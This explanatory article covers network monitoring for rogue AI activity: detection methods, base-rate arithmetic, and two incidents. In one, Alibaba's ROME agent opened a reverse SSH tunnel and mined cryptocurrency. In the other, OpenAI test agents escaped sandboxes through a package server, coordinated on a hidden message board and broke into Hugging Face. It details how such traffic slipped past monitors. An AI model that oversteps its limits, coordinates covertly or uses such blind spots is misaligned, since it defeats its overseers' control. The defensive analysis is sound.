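# Network traffic monitoring as a way to detect rogue AI activity

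## What a network monitor sees and why an AI needs the network

Network traffic monitoring means recording and examining the data that passes between computers to find faults, intrusions and misuse. Some monitors keep full copies of the traffic, but most keep flow records, which summarise each connection (the addresses and ports at either end, the times, the byte counts) and leave out the content. Security teams have used these records for decades, nearly always with human intruders in mind. They now also have to look for rogue AI activity, meaning actions by an AI system that its operator did not authorise, whether or not the system has a hostile aim.

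The system is usually an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a browser. The model often runs on a different machine from the tools, the tools fetch pages and send commands to other computers, and agents that work together have to pass messages. A rogue AI therefore can't act at a distance without sending something over a network, but its traffic can be hard to distinguish because ordinary software constantly sends similar data to similar places.

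### What an AI has to send

Developers who run an agent on their own machines usually put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's code can reach. If the agent acts beyond the organisation's network, it produces egress, which is traffic to an outside destination. It might connect to an unfamiliar server, or send a request out through the package server, the internal service that supplies software packages to machines without direct internet access. The agent's reasoning produces no egress, because the model runs in the same data centre. A rogue agent's model traffic stays on the internal network, where it looks like the large volume of legitimate model traffic.

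Agents that coordinate with each other, or that control machines they have entered, leave a different pattern because they need a command-and-control (C2) channel to send instructions and receive results. Human intruders need one too, and defenders have long looked for beacons, the regular messages a compromised machine sends to request instructions or report that it is active. An AI also generates traffic to its model. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, every reasoning step sends a request over the internet and receives a reply.

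Copying a model to another machine takes one large transfer, because the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are big files. After that, the only data exchanged is between the model and whoever uses it. This exchange is far smaller, and it may never cross a network if the model and its user share a machine.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument that a rogue AI depends on the network. The study examines how outside observers might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, and draws on 14 interviews with specialists in AI security, intelligence and related fields. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that running a frontier-capable model takes at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and seventy-two or more for some designs. The argument is that few organisations have such machines,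 so most of the world's frontier reasoning happens at a small number of cloud providers, and an agent that needs reasoning of that quality must send its requests to one of them. A defender can therefore watch for traffic to those providers' addresses, which the same interviewee called "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

The argument is good, but it leaves out a lot. It does not apply to an agent inside its developer's network, where the model is already local, and it weakens as smaller models improve. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought models on consumer hardware were too limited to worry about, but that is one person's judgement from the first half of 2026 and could soon be out of date. Bollinger and colleagues concede that an agent running wholly on its operator's own hardware leaves almost no traces visible from outside. They also describe an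 agent that an institution deploys on purpose, with wide access, and that then drifts beyond what anyone intended. It does not need to acquire anything or go anywhere new, and all its connections are authorised, so network evidence is of little use until it starts trying to get resources nobody gave it.

### Four places to watch from

Where a defender records network traffic affects what they can learn from it, and they can detect some kinds of rogue activity only from certain places in the network.

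Software on the machine itself, the host, can record the most. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a tool that looks for agents on company laptops running Windows. They were concerned with agents that employees install without approval, mostly with good intentions, and they tested the tool on synthetic agents. The tool reads the list of running programs, the list of open connections and the recent lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. It can then show that a particular Python script, started by a particular user, holds a connection to a model provider and has also opened a command shell. Only monitoring on the host can tie a connection to a program in this way. Bollinger and colleagues note that monitoring in the operating system's kernel keeps recording even if an agent alters its own logs, which adds some protection against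 tampering.

Somebody must install the software on every machine that matters, and some machines cannot run it. Periodic scans also miss some agents. In Canale and Soulis's experiments, only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently, and the tool missed agents inside a Linux compartment on the same laptop.

A firewall or proxy at the boundary of an organisation handles the external traffic of every machine behind it, including machines that cannot run monitoring software. Canale and Soulis list four limits of this position. The boundary device records a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider look identical. Laptops spend much of their time on other networks. A model that runs locally generates no external traffic. Encryption increasingly hides details that used to be sent in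 the open. Beyond these four, a boundary device does not record traffic between internal machines, which matters a good deal if agents are coordinating inside a data centre. The defender needs sensors within the network to monitor that traffic.

Cloud companies and internet providers carry the traffic of many customers, so they can notice when the same odd connections come from, say, forty unrelated organisations, a pattern none of the forty could see alone. Cloud companies also hold billing and hardware-use records. But a provider rarely knows what a customer has authorised, and an agent's spending may not stand out. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might generate five million output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) a day at a cost of about $75, a small amount in most corporate cloud bills. They also point out that the companies able to see these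 patterns are mostly not the ones watching for AI safety problems.

Encryption ends at the destination service. A model provider can read each request, tie it to an account and a key, and follow the agent's reasoning step by step, unless the customer has an agreement that switches off logging, as some enterprise customers do. A company under attack is also a destination, so it can examine the requests it receives in full detail. But it can't see the sender's end, so it has to work out from the requests whether a person, a script or an agent sent them.

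### What encryption hides

Nearly all traffic to web services is now encrypted with TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. TLS hides the content of requests and replies, including the exact page or function the client asked for. A network monitor can still see the traffic metadata, which includes the destination address, timing, packet sizes and total volume. It can usually also see the server's name, which the client sends unencrypted at the start of the connection, and the DNS lookup that comes before it. The way a program opens an encrypted connection can also reveal which software library it uses.

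The server name is becoming harder to see because a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, conceals it. Canale and Soulis report that, according to the published standard, this does not protect the server's identity while DNS queries or addresses remain visible. Addresses have also become less informative. Many services sit behind content-delivery networks, which serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same machines, so an address may identify only the large company hosting the destination. Resellers and relays add another intermediary, with its own name, between the agent and its model. In the laptop tests, the tool could attribute a connection to a provider behind a shared delivery network only for the one to five minutes that the laptop kept the DNS lookup cached.

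Packet sizes and timing remain visible even when traffic is encrypted, and researchers have used them to identify model traffic with some success. An organisation can also decrypt its own traffic by configuring its machines to trust a proxy that decrypts each connection, inspects it and encrypts it again. This makes the content readable, but it reduces privacy, and some software doesn't work through such a proxy.

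### How traffic becomes an alert

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as an address, a domain name or a distinctive string of bytes, that an investigator has extracted from an intrusion. Defenders load a list of signatures into their monitors, which check each new connection against it and raise an alert when one matches. Analysts like signatures because they can look up why a pattern is on the list. But a signature can only catch something that has been seen before. One of the specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each job, so two incidents have nothing in common for a signature to match.

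Anomaly detection flags traffic that differs from normal behaviour. The defender collects traffic for some weeks and measures features such as how many destinations each machine contacts in an hour, how much it sends and at what times. Software fits a model to those features, scores new traffic by its distance from the model, and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. In principle this catches activity nobody has seen before, but a new project or a software update also moves traffic away from the model. If an intruder was active while the defender collected the original traffic, the model includes the intruder's activity as normal.

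With an allowlist, the defender lists the approved destinations and the firewall blocks everything else. This is the natural choice for a sandbox, because the code inside has few legitimate reasons to connect to anything. The log of refused connections is also useful, since a program that keeps trying addresses it has no reason to contact is worth investigating even if every attempt fails. An allowlist is weak if it includes a service that will store, fetch or forward data for anyone, because a connection to that service could serve almost any purpose.

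Volume alarms are the simplest kind. A monitor adds up the bytes that each machine sends to outside destinations over an hour or a day and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. These alarms suit large thefts, such as copying model weights, but they miss any theft that stays under the limit. The limit has to be higher than the largest legitimate transfer, which may be very large in a company that moves data sets all day. An hourly limit also misses a large total that builds up slowly over weeks, so a careful defender keeps running totals as well.

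Canale and Soulis point out a limit of detecting agents by behaviour alone. Suppose an agent keeps a connection open to a model provider and runs commands on the laptop between messages. If the model provider is replaced with another web service, such as a software index, and nothing else changes, the result is an ordinary automation script, which they call the agent's behavioural twin. A detector that looks only at behaviour (the number and timing of connections, which program started which) must classify the two the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the script. They acknowledge that this is trivially true, but it affected the results of their tests. They ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times, and two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. Their own tool flagged none of the twins, because it also checks which service is at the other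 end, and it found every agent in most of the runs.

The paper acknowledges that it did not test a richer detector, which could use the rhythm in which models stream their answers or the delay between an answer and the next command. All the tests ran on a single workstation. The false-alarm rate matters most, and nine harmless workloads are too few to show whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

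### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, 10 of them malicious. The company buys a detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be an excellent result on most tests.

The detector catches an average of 9.9 of the 10 malicious flows and flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Analysts receive about 10,010 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real. The detector's precision, the share of alerts that point to a real incident, is therefore about one in a thousand. At five minutes an alert, reading the queue would take 834 hours, a full working day for about 104 people. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because analysts would get 10 real alerts instead of 9.9 and the same 10,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm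 rate to about one in a million.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

When P(I) is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-alarm rate P(A | not I) is also tiny. People tend to forget about P(I) when they hear "99% accurate", a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

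Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem for a long time. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculated its effect on the system logs of a small office with a few dozen users. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are true if detection is perfect, and 58% are true if the detection rate is a more realistic 70%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true even with perfect detection, and he remarked that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose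 faith in a warning device well before half of its warnings are false.

One way to reduce the share of false alerts is to monitor a network with little traffic. If the same detector monitors a group of sandboxes that make 10,000 outside connections a day, with the same 10 malicious flows among them, it produces 10 false alerts and 9.9 true ones. Half the alerts are now real, and one person can read them all in a morning. This is a strong reason to think that a developer monitoring its own sandboxes has a far easier task than a company looking for an AI intruder in general office traffic.

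The other is to combine signals. In the example of the 10 million flows, we could add two further tests, both mediocre, that each catch 90% of malicious flows and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. An analyst would then get an alert only if every test flags the same flow.

| Tests that must all fire | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
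| With one further independent test | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| With two further independent tests | 8.0 | 1 | 89% |
| With two further tests, each firing on half of the false alerts that remain | 8.0 | 2,500 | 0.3% |

Two poor tests raise the precision from 0.1% to 89%, but miss two of the ten malicious flows. The last row of the table shows how much of that gain depends on the tests being independent, meaning that a harmless flow that sets off one test is no more likely than any other harmless flow to set off the next. Real traffic often violates this. For example, a harmless new nightly backup can set off a volume alarm, a timing test and a destination test together, because it sends a large volume of data at an odd hour to an unfamiliar address.

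Dependence between tests also causes problems under the opposite rule, where the defender raises an alert if any one test fires, to miss as few malicious flows as possible. Three independent tests that each miss 10% of malicious flows would together miss one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the destination's reputation, they will all miss a malicious flow to a reputable cloud service.

It follows that the useful combinations bring together evidence from different places. The laptop tool has a rule of this sort: it reports a probable agent when a program both talks to a model service and has a command shell among the programs it started. The one fact is about the far end of the connection and the other about the machine. A developer's many harmless scripts open shells, and a chat application talks to a model, but fewer harmless programs do both. (Approved agents do, of course, which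 is why such a tool also needs a list of what the company allows.)

### Out of the laboratory

Better statistics would not remove all of the difficulty. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had worked so well for recommending products and filtering spam but so badly for finding intrusions in working networks, despite a large and optimistic research literature. They argued that this was partly because learning methods are good at recognising more of what they have already met, whereas anomaly detection requires them to recognise what they have not. Mistakes also matter more in intrusion detection. A bad book recommendation does no real harm, while each false alarm takes an analyst's time and each missed intrusion may be disastrous. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour in volume, duration and type that "normal" is hard to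 define, and there was little good public data for testing because real traffic is private. Even when a detector flags an unusual flow, an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful, a problem they called the semantic gap. Rather than reject the approach, Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep the target narrow and to understand what the detector was responding to.

People still make this complaint sixteen years later. An AI security engineer who used to work in detection told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded" at flagging anomalous behaviour automatically, and that signatures curated by people had worked better. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives the opposite advice. Attackers now change their infrastructure too fast for defenders to rely on fixed indicators alone, so defenders should flag departures from a baseline. The two views may be closer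 than they look, because Kutscher's examples are quite specific. They include unauthorised access to network equipment and unusual bulk requests to a service, which is close to what Sommer and Paxson recommended.

### How long intruders stay, and who notices

Kutscher's figures are about the best available evidence of how well detection works in practice. They come from more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They concern human intruders, and he does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had been hired under false pretences. For one backdoor, which intruders planted on network appliances, the time approached 400 days.

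Mandiant attributes the rise in the median to intruders who settle in equipment at the edge of the network, which typically lacks standard monitoring. The long stays therefore happen in devices such as routers and remote-access gateways, which carry a lot of traffic but can't run host software. Old logs would help to reconstruct such an intrusion, but many organisations delete theirs after 90 days, so by the time they discover a 400-day intrusion, the evidence of how it began is gone.

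Kutscher reports that organisations found the initial evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. The median delay before discovery was nine days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 days when it heard from someone outside. These figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and led to a call to professional investigators.

Speed is the other worry. Often one criminal group breaks into a network and then sells or passes the access to another. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alert that sits in a queue until morning is of little use against attackers who move that fast, and an AI agent that works without pauses gives defenders no more time than a well-organised criminal does.

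No comparable figures exist for AI intruders. One reason, according to another interviewee in the study by Bollinger and colleagues, is that the staff who handle alerts do not record whether an attack involved AI, since it makes no difference to stopping the attack. Bollinger and colleagues also had no confirmed real-world case of lost control on which to test their framework when they published it in June 2026.

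### Two expectations

Bollinger and colleagues present two views of whether network monitoring can detect a rogue AI. The first is that the AI needs a connection to reach a model, a tool, another agent or somewhere new to host its weights, so a defender who watches the few places where such connections must pass will find it. The second is that the AI can hide in ordinary cloud traffic. A capable agent "needs only to look normal", they write, and normal traffic now includes constant encrypted connections from developers' machines to model providers, code repositories and cloud storage. One interviewee thought it futile to try to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces, and would monitor agents the way defenders already monitor human attackers.

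The two views lead to different predictions about real incidents. If necessary traffic exposes the AI, the first warning should be a network alert raised while the activity is still going on. If ordinary traffic hides it, the first warning should come from somewhere else, such as a victim, a bill or a person reading the agent's output, and investigators should find the connections afterwards in records that had raised no alarm. In an intermediate case, the monitor raises an alert in time, but nobody acts on it because it looks like the other 10,000 alerts. For each incident, then, one needs to know when the first alert fired, what triggered it, and how long it took a person to understand it.

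## Alibaba's ROME agent: firewall alerts during training

ROME is a language model that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long tasks, mostly programming, with software tools. *Let It Flow*, the team's technical report from the end of 2025, describes how a firewall raised alerts about the team's training servers and how the team traced them to an agent. According to the team, the agent acted without instruction and no human attacker took part. This is the clearest published case of egress monitoring exposing an agent, because the first warning was a network alert that came while the activity was still going on.

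### From the first alert to the agent

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, leaves a trace that records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The team's sandbox software, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. It includes a proxy that controls outbound access and enforces a separate network policy for each sandbox. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall was another layer outside the proxy.

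Early one morning, on an unspecified date, the firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected that someone had misconfigured the egress controls or that an outsider had broken in.

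An outside attack was a reasonable guess because the security company Trend Micro had documented criminals running mining software on Alibaba's cloud servers. They tried to uninstall the security software that comes with each server, and some of their malware added firewall rules to drop packets from Alibaba's internal addresses.

But the violations kept returning across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training traces, and found that the odd outbound traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. In the model logs for those episodes, they found that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic.

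In what Alibaba's researchers call the most striking instance, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel, a form of remote access, from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. The researchers also found cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors (GPUs) set aside for training. Neither activity was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

### Why the traffic stood out

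SSH is the standard protocol for encrypted remote login. Most firewalls block SSH connections from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside machine can then open its own connections back through it. The firewall treats all of this traffic as one outbound connection and its replies, so the rules against inbound traffic never apply.

An SSH session to an unknown outside address stands out much more on a training server than on an office network, where engineers use SSH all day. A monitor can recognise SSH on any port because the software identifies its protocol in clear text before encryption begins. The request to forward connections backwards is encrypted, however, so a firewall log would normally show only a long outbound SSH session. The team needed other evidence, most likely the agent's own commands, to know that it was a reverse tunnel.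 They do not list the tunnel among the things the firewall flagged, so the firewall may have missed it, and they may have found it only when they read the traces.

Mining produces a different traffic pattern. Most miners join a pool, a service that divides the computation among many machines and shares out the reward. While the mining program runs, it stays connected to the pool, receiving short descriptions of work and sending back short results. This involves too little data to trigger an alarm based on volume. A monitor can instead match the pool's address against a list, recognise the pool's protocol if the traffic is unencrypted, or detect the steady exchange of small messages.

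Training servers exchange huge amounts of data with each other but have few reasons to contact outside systems, and those reasons are fairly predictable, such as fetching software. An unfamiliar destination is therefore more informative than it would be in an office, which eases the base-rate problem. High processor use, the usual warning sign on the machine itself, is less helpful because a training cluster should be busy anyway. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to suspect mining when a server's processor use stays above 80% or keeps returning there. Its Security Center, a separate product from the firewall, also sends alerts about mining programs, contact with mining pools and visits to malicious domains. The ROME team does not say which rule the firewall applied.

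### How accurate mining detection is

A list of known pools should produce few false alarms, but if the miner uses a new pool or a relay, the monitor must rely on the connection's behaviour. Port numbers, which normally indicate the type of service, don't help much. *Demystifying Cryptocurrency Mining Attacks* (2021), which examined traffic to Ethereum, Monero and Zcash pools, notes that miners often use web and email ports to get past firewalls.

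Researchers have therefore turned to machine learning, as in *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019), and were still studying the subject in 2026, when *CryptoCatch* appeared. Accuracy figures from this kind of work don't show how precise a classifier would be on a working cluster, where mining may be absent for months and where harmless programs, such as those that report a machine's health, also hold connections open and send small messages at regular intervals. The 2021 researchers, for instance, trained their classifier on an existing data set, and a score on such a set measures only how well the classifier separates mining from the other traffic in the set.

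Commercial practice has moved towards combining evidence. The monitoring company Datadog had a rule that looked for programs launched with options typical of miners. According to Datadog's *Crypto miner process observed*, it replaced that rule in April 2026 with one that combines several mining signals into a single alert, which it describes as higher-fidelity. Datadog sells the product, so this is not an independent measurement, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic of combining tests.

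The ROME team did not publish an accuracy figure for the firewall alerts, the number of alerts, or the share that turned out to be unrelated to the agent. They describe what the firewall detected as "consistent with" mining, and state the mining as a fact only when they describe the diverted GPUs.

### Why the firewall needed the agent's log

Like any device at the network boundary, the firewall could identify the server that opened a connection but not the program. ROCK runs several tasks on the same machine, alongside other software. The server would send much the same packets whether an employee seeking private profit, an intruder with a stolen password, a software package with a hidden miner or an agent had started the mining. More detailed network records would not have distinguished these cases, because the cases differ in what happened on the machine before it sent the first packet.

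The trace shows the task, the agent's command and the output that came back. In one of ROCK's operating modes, every request from the agent to its model also passes through the developers' proxy with the full history of the episode attached. An outside observer, such as a company that finds an unknown agent in its network, would not have a comparable record.

Firewall alerts that coincide with tool calls are weak evidence that the agents caused them if the agents call tools most of the time. Suppose the firewall raises ten alerts about a server at unrelated moments. If the agents on that server are calling tools 30% of the time, the chance that all ten alerts fall within tool calls is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, so a perfect match would be persuasive. If they are calling tools 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. Agents in training call tools almost constantly,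 and with thousands of sandboxes running, any alert coincides with some episode. A match is therefore good evidence only if it involves the right machine and a small set of episodes. The team refers to "specific episodes" but gives no numbers.

The contents of the logs are therefore the stronger evidence. If the trace shows the agent issuing a command to open a tunnel, and the firewall records a matching connection from the same server seconds later, coincidence is unlikely. Each log also makes up for a weakness in the other. A trace may contain a command that failed or only simulated a connection, while the firewall log shows that packets left the server. The team also used the firewall alerts to decide which traces to read. ROME's training used more than a million traces, and at five minutes each, one person would need about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 working years, to read a million.

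The original suspicion of misconfigured egress controls may also have been partly right. ROCK's proxy should have stopped these connections, and the team does not explain how they got past it. Tracing the traffic to the agent's command does not rule out a misconfigured policy that let it through. The outer firewall did not stop everything either, since the agent opened the tunnel and used it.

### Doubts about the account

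This account comes entirely from about a page written by the developers. They do not publish the commands, addresses, the number of episodes or GPUs, or how long the activity lasted. No outside investigator has published a forensic report. The delay between the first alert and the correct explanation is also unknown, though the violations recurred over several runs in that time.

There is no count of what the firewall missed, either. The team could have produced one by searching every trace for commands that opened outside connections and checking how many had set off an alert. They analysed the logs from their whole data set statistically, but published only broad categories of unsafe behaviour. They then built training examples in which the agent meets a security hazard and acts safely. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), they also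 tightened the restrictions on the model.

Press coverage added no evidence. The story spread in March 2026 after Alexander Long, the head of the AI company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that Alibaba, the research teams and the lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately respond to questions. Some retellings introduced errors. SC Media, for example, dated the alerts to 3–7 March, which is impossible because the report describing them was uploaded on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

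The agent may not have been ROME. The passage on the incident never uses that name, and it appears in the part of the report about preparing training data, for which the team also used recorded attempts by other models. Elsewhere, the team names Anthropic's Claude and a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder, as teacher models whose behaviour ROME learned from. But the passage refers to reinforcement-learning traces and attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was the model being trained. If it was a teacher model, the firewall evidence would still be valid, but ROME's reinforcement learning could not explain the behaviour.

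Some readers suspected that a person was behind the mining, either an employee or an outsider who had planted instructions in something the agent read. The team rules out prompts that asked for mining or tunnelling. They do not report checking the files, packages and pages the agent read during its tasks, although they knew of the risk and planted malicious files of that kind in their later safety tests. Outsiders do try this method, and in June 2026 China's computer emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, can trick users into running mining software (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*).

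The matter would be easier to settle if it were known who ran the machine that accepted the reverse tunnel's connection, and who owned the account or wallet that a miner normally gives the pool for payment. If either belonged to a known criminal or an employee, there would be strong reason to doubt the team's explanation. That explanation would be much stronger if the tunnel led to a public relay that accepts anyone and the wallet was a made-up string or an example copied from a manual.

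The agent's motive is even less clear. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The Block took this to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science interpreted the behaviours as a by-product of training, with no conscious decision. The team quotes none of the agent's reasoning, so there isn't enough published evidence to tell which interpretation is right, and The Block's goes well beyond that evidence.

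After the story spread, an X account called FutureLab2025 posted a reply that readers took to come from Alibaba. The post said the model had been told to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and, without being asked, simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. This is a plausible explanation for the mining, and far less alarming than an agent seeking money, but it does not explain the tunnel. It also fits poorly with the report. The post says monitoring caught the behaviour immediately, inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no effect on anything outside, whereas the report says the team at first misread the alerts and describes behaviour beyond the intended sandbox, including a working connection to an outside address. The post may concern only one of several episodes. If it is about the same events, the two accounts cannot both be right about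 whether traffic left the sandbox, and the firewall log that could settle the question has not been published.

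## OpenAI's research network, May to July 2026: which alerts fired

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Their assigned task was only to attack practice software, and no human attacker took part. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. It gives far more dates than the ROME team did, some exact to the minute, which lets us compare what the monitoring registered with what the agents were doing at the time. OpenAI had several warnings over nearly two months. Its firmest response before the attack, in early July, delayed the agents by about two days.

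The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

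### The permitted routes

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access. Others could use a web cache, which fetched pages under central rules, or a package server, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the benchmark environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages through this server.

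When an agent installs a package, its container requests it from the package server, which either returns a stored copy or fetches one from a public registry and stores it. A good security argument for this arrangement is that the containers never contact an outside machine and the defender has only one service to watch. But the design also required every sandbox to have a connection to the package server, which needed internet access and had storage that all the agents could read.

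OpenAI meant its network controls to prevent three problems, all of which occurred: uncontrolled outbound traffic, the use of prohibited destinations, and "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

### Signals and responses

The misuse began on 20 April, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to the package server. On 12 May, during a training run, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them make the server send requests to outside addresses of their choice, and a month later they had administrator rights on the server.

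The table below draws on the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

| Date (UTC) | What staff or systems registered | What people concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
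| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a stepping stone to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package server late on 4 July, and monitoring raised an alert on 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
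| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed | OpenAI reports no alert, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01 | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 9 July | Outbound controls refused an agent's direct connection to the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server | OpenAI reports no alert |
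| 19 July | At 12:03 a security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server | Responders traced the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | After checking with Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the intrusion |

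The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, in a two-week period for which OpenAI reports no alerts. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's July statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is true only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to recognise an attack that had started on its own network. The alert of 19 July concerned agents tampering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the technical report treats that tampering as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Responders connected the two only the next day, through the stored credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face had also found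 the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

Only one of the three alerts, for a port sweep, was clearly about network traffic. In a port sweep, a machine tries to connect to many others to find out which services they run, and security teams have watched for this for decades. The alert of 5 July followed an outage. The alert of 19 July was about identity-related calls, which are requests involving accounts and permissions. A defender would normally find these in a service's audit log, not in flow records. The calls probably stood out because a package server's account has few tasks, much as an SSH session stands out on a training server. The port sweep took place inside the network, and OpenAI mentions no alert from the outer boundary, which the attack traffic had to cross.

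### Why the traffic looked ordinary

An agent that reached the internet through the package server produced two connections. The first ran from its container to the package server, which OpenAI allowed. The second ran from the package server to an outside machine, the same way the server fetches packages. A sensor inside the network would have recorded the first connection, and a sensor at the boundary would have recorded the second. The agent's real destination was in its request to the package server. To see that an agent was browsing the web, someone had to match the two connections or read the server's request log.

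On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and the outbound controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet by sending its traffic through the package server, because the controls did not stop connections the server made on the agent's behalf.

Traffic at the boundary still contained some clues. A package server needs to contact only a fairly short list of sites, mostly public registries. The first outside page the agents reached on 8 July was an open-source project's bug tracker, which has no obvious place on such a list. An allowlist for the package server itself, and not just for the containers, should have blocked and logged that request. OpenAI doesn't describe what limits applied to the server's outbound traffic, but they didn't stop the agents from reaching arbitrary addresses.

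An allowlist might have helped less later on. An AI company has many ordinary reasons to download from Hugging Face, so its allowlist could easily have included the site. The agents also sent requests through public web utilities and through a sandbox they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal, so the address visible at the boundary was often not the final destination. On 12 July an agent used the package server to bring in a private file of 731 megabytes. Software packages can be that large, so a volume alarm set for a package server might well not have fired.

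The web cache had a similar weakness. On 26 May, in a different workload, agents used the cache to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a web search through it. The connection from OpenAI's side went to Hugging Face, and the relay forwarded the search elsewhere. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion.

OpenAI had given many workloads the same login to install software from the package server, so the user names in the server's records could not distinguish one agent from another. An analyst who noticed a strange file would have needed other evidence, such as the container's address or the agent's transcript, to find out which agent had created it. The login also allowed the agents to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw, so there was no break-in for a monitor to detect.

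OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads when it rebuilt the server. But the agents built their next message board using requests that needed no login, which presumably left even less information to identify them.

The messages on the board also never left the research network, since one agent wrote them to the package server and another read them from it. Before the rebuild the agents left their notes in files, and afterwards they wrote them in folder names. In a flow record, either method would look like the installation of a small package, which is also a short exchange between a container and the package server. The evidence was on the server, in the file and folder names and in the requests that created them.

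### What METR and Redwood Research found

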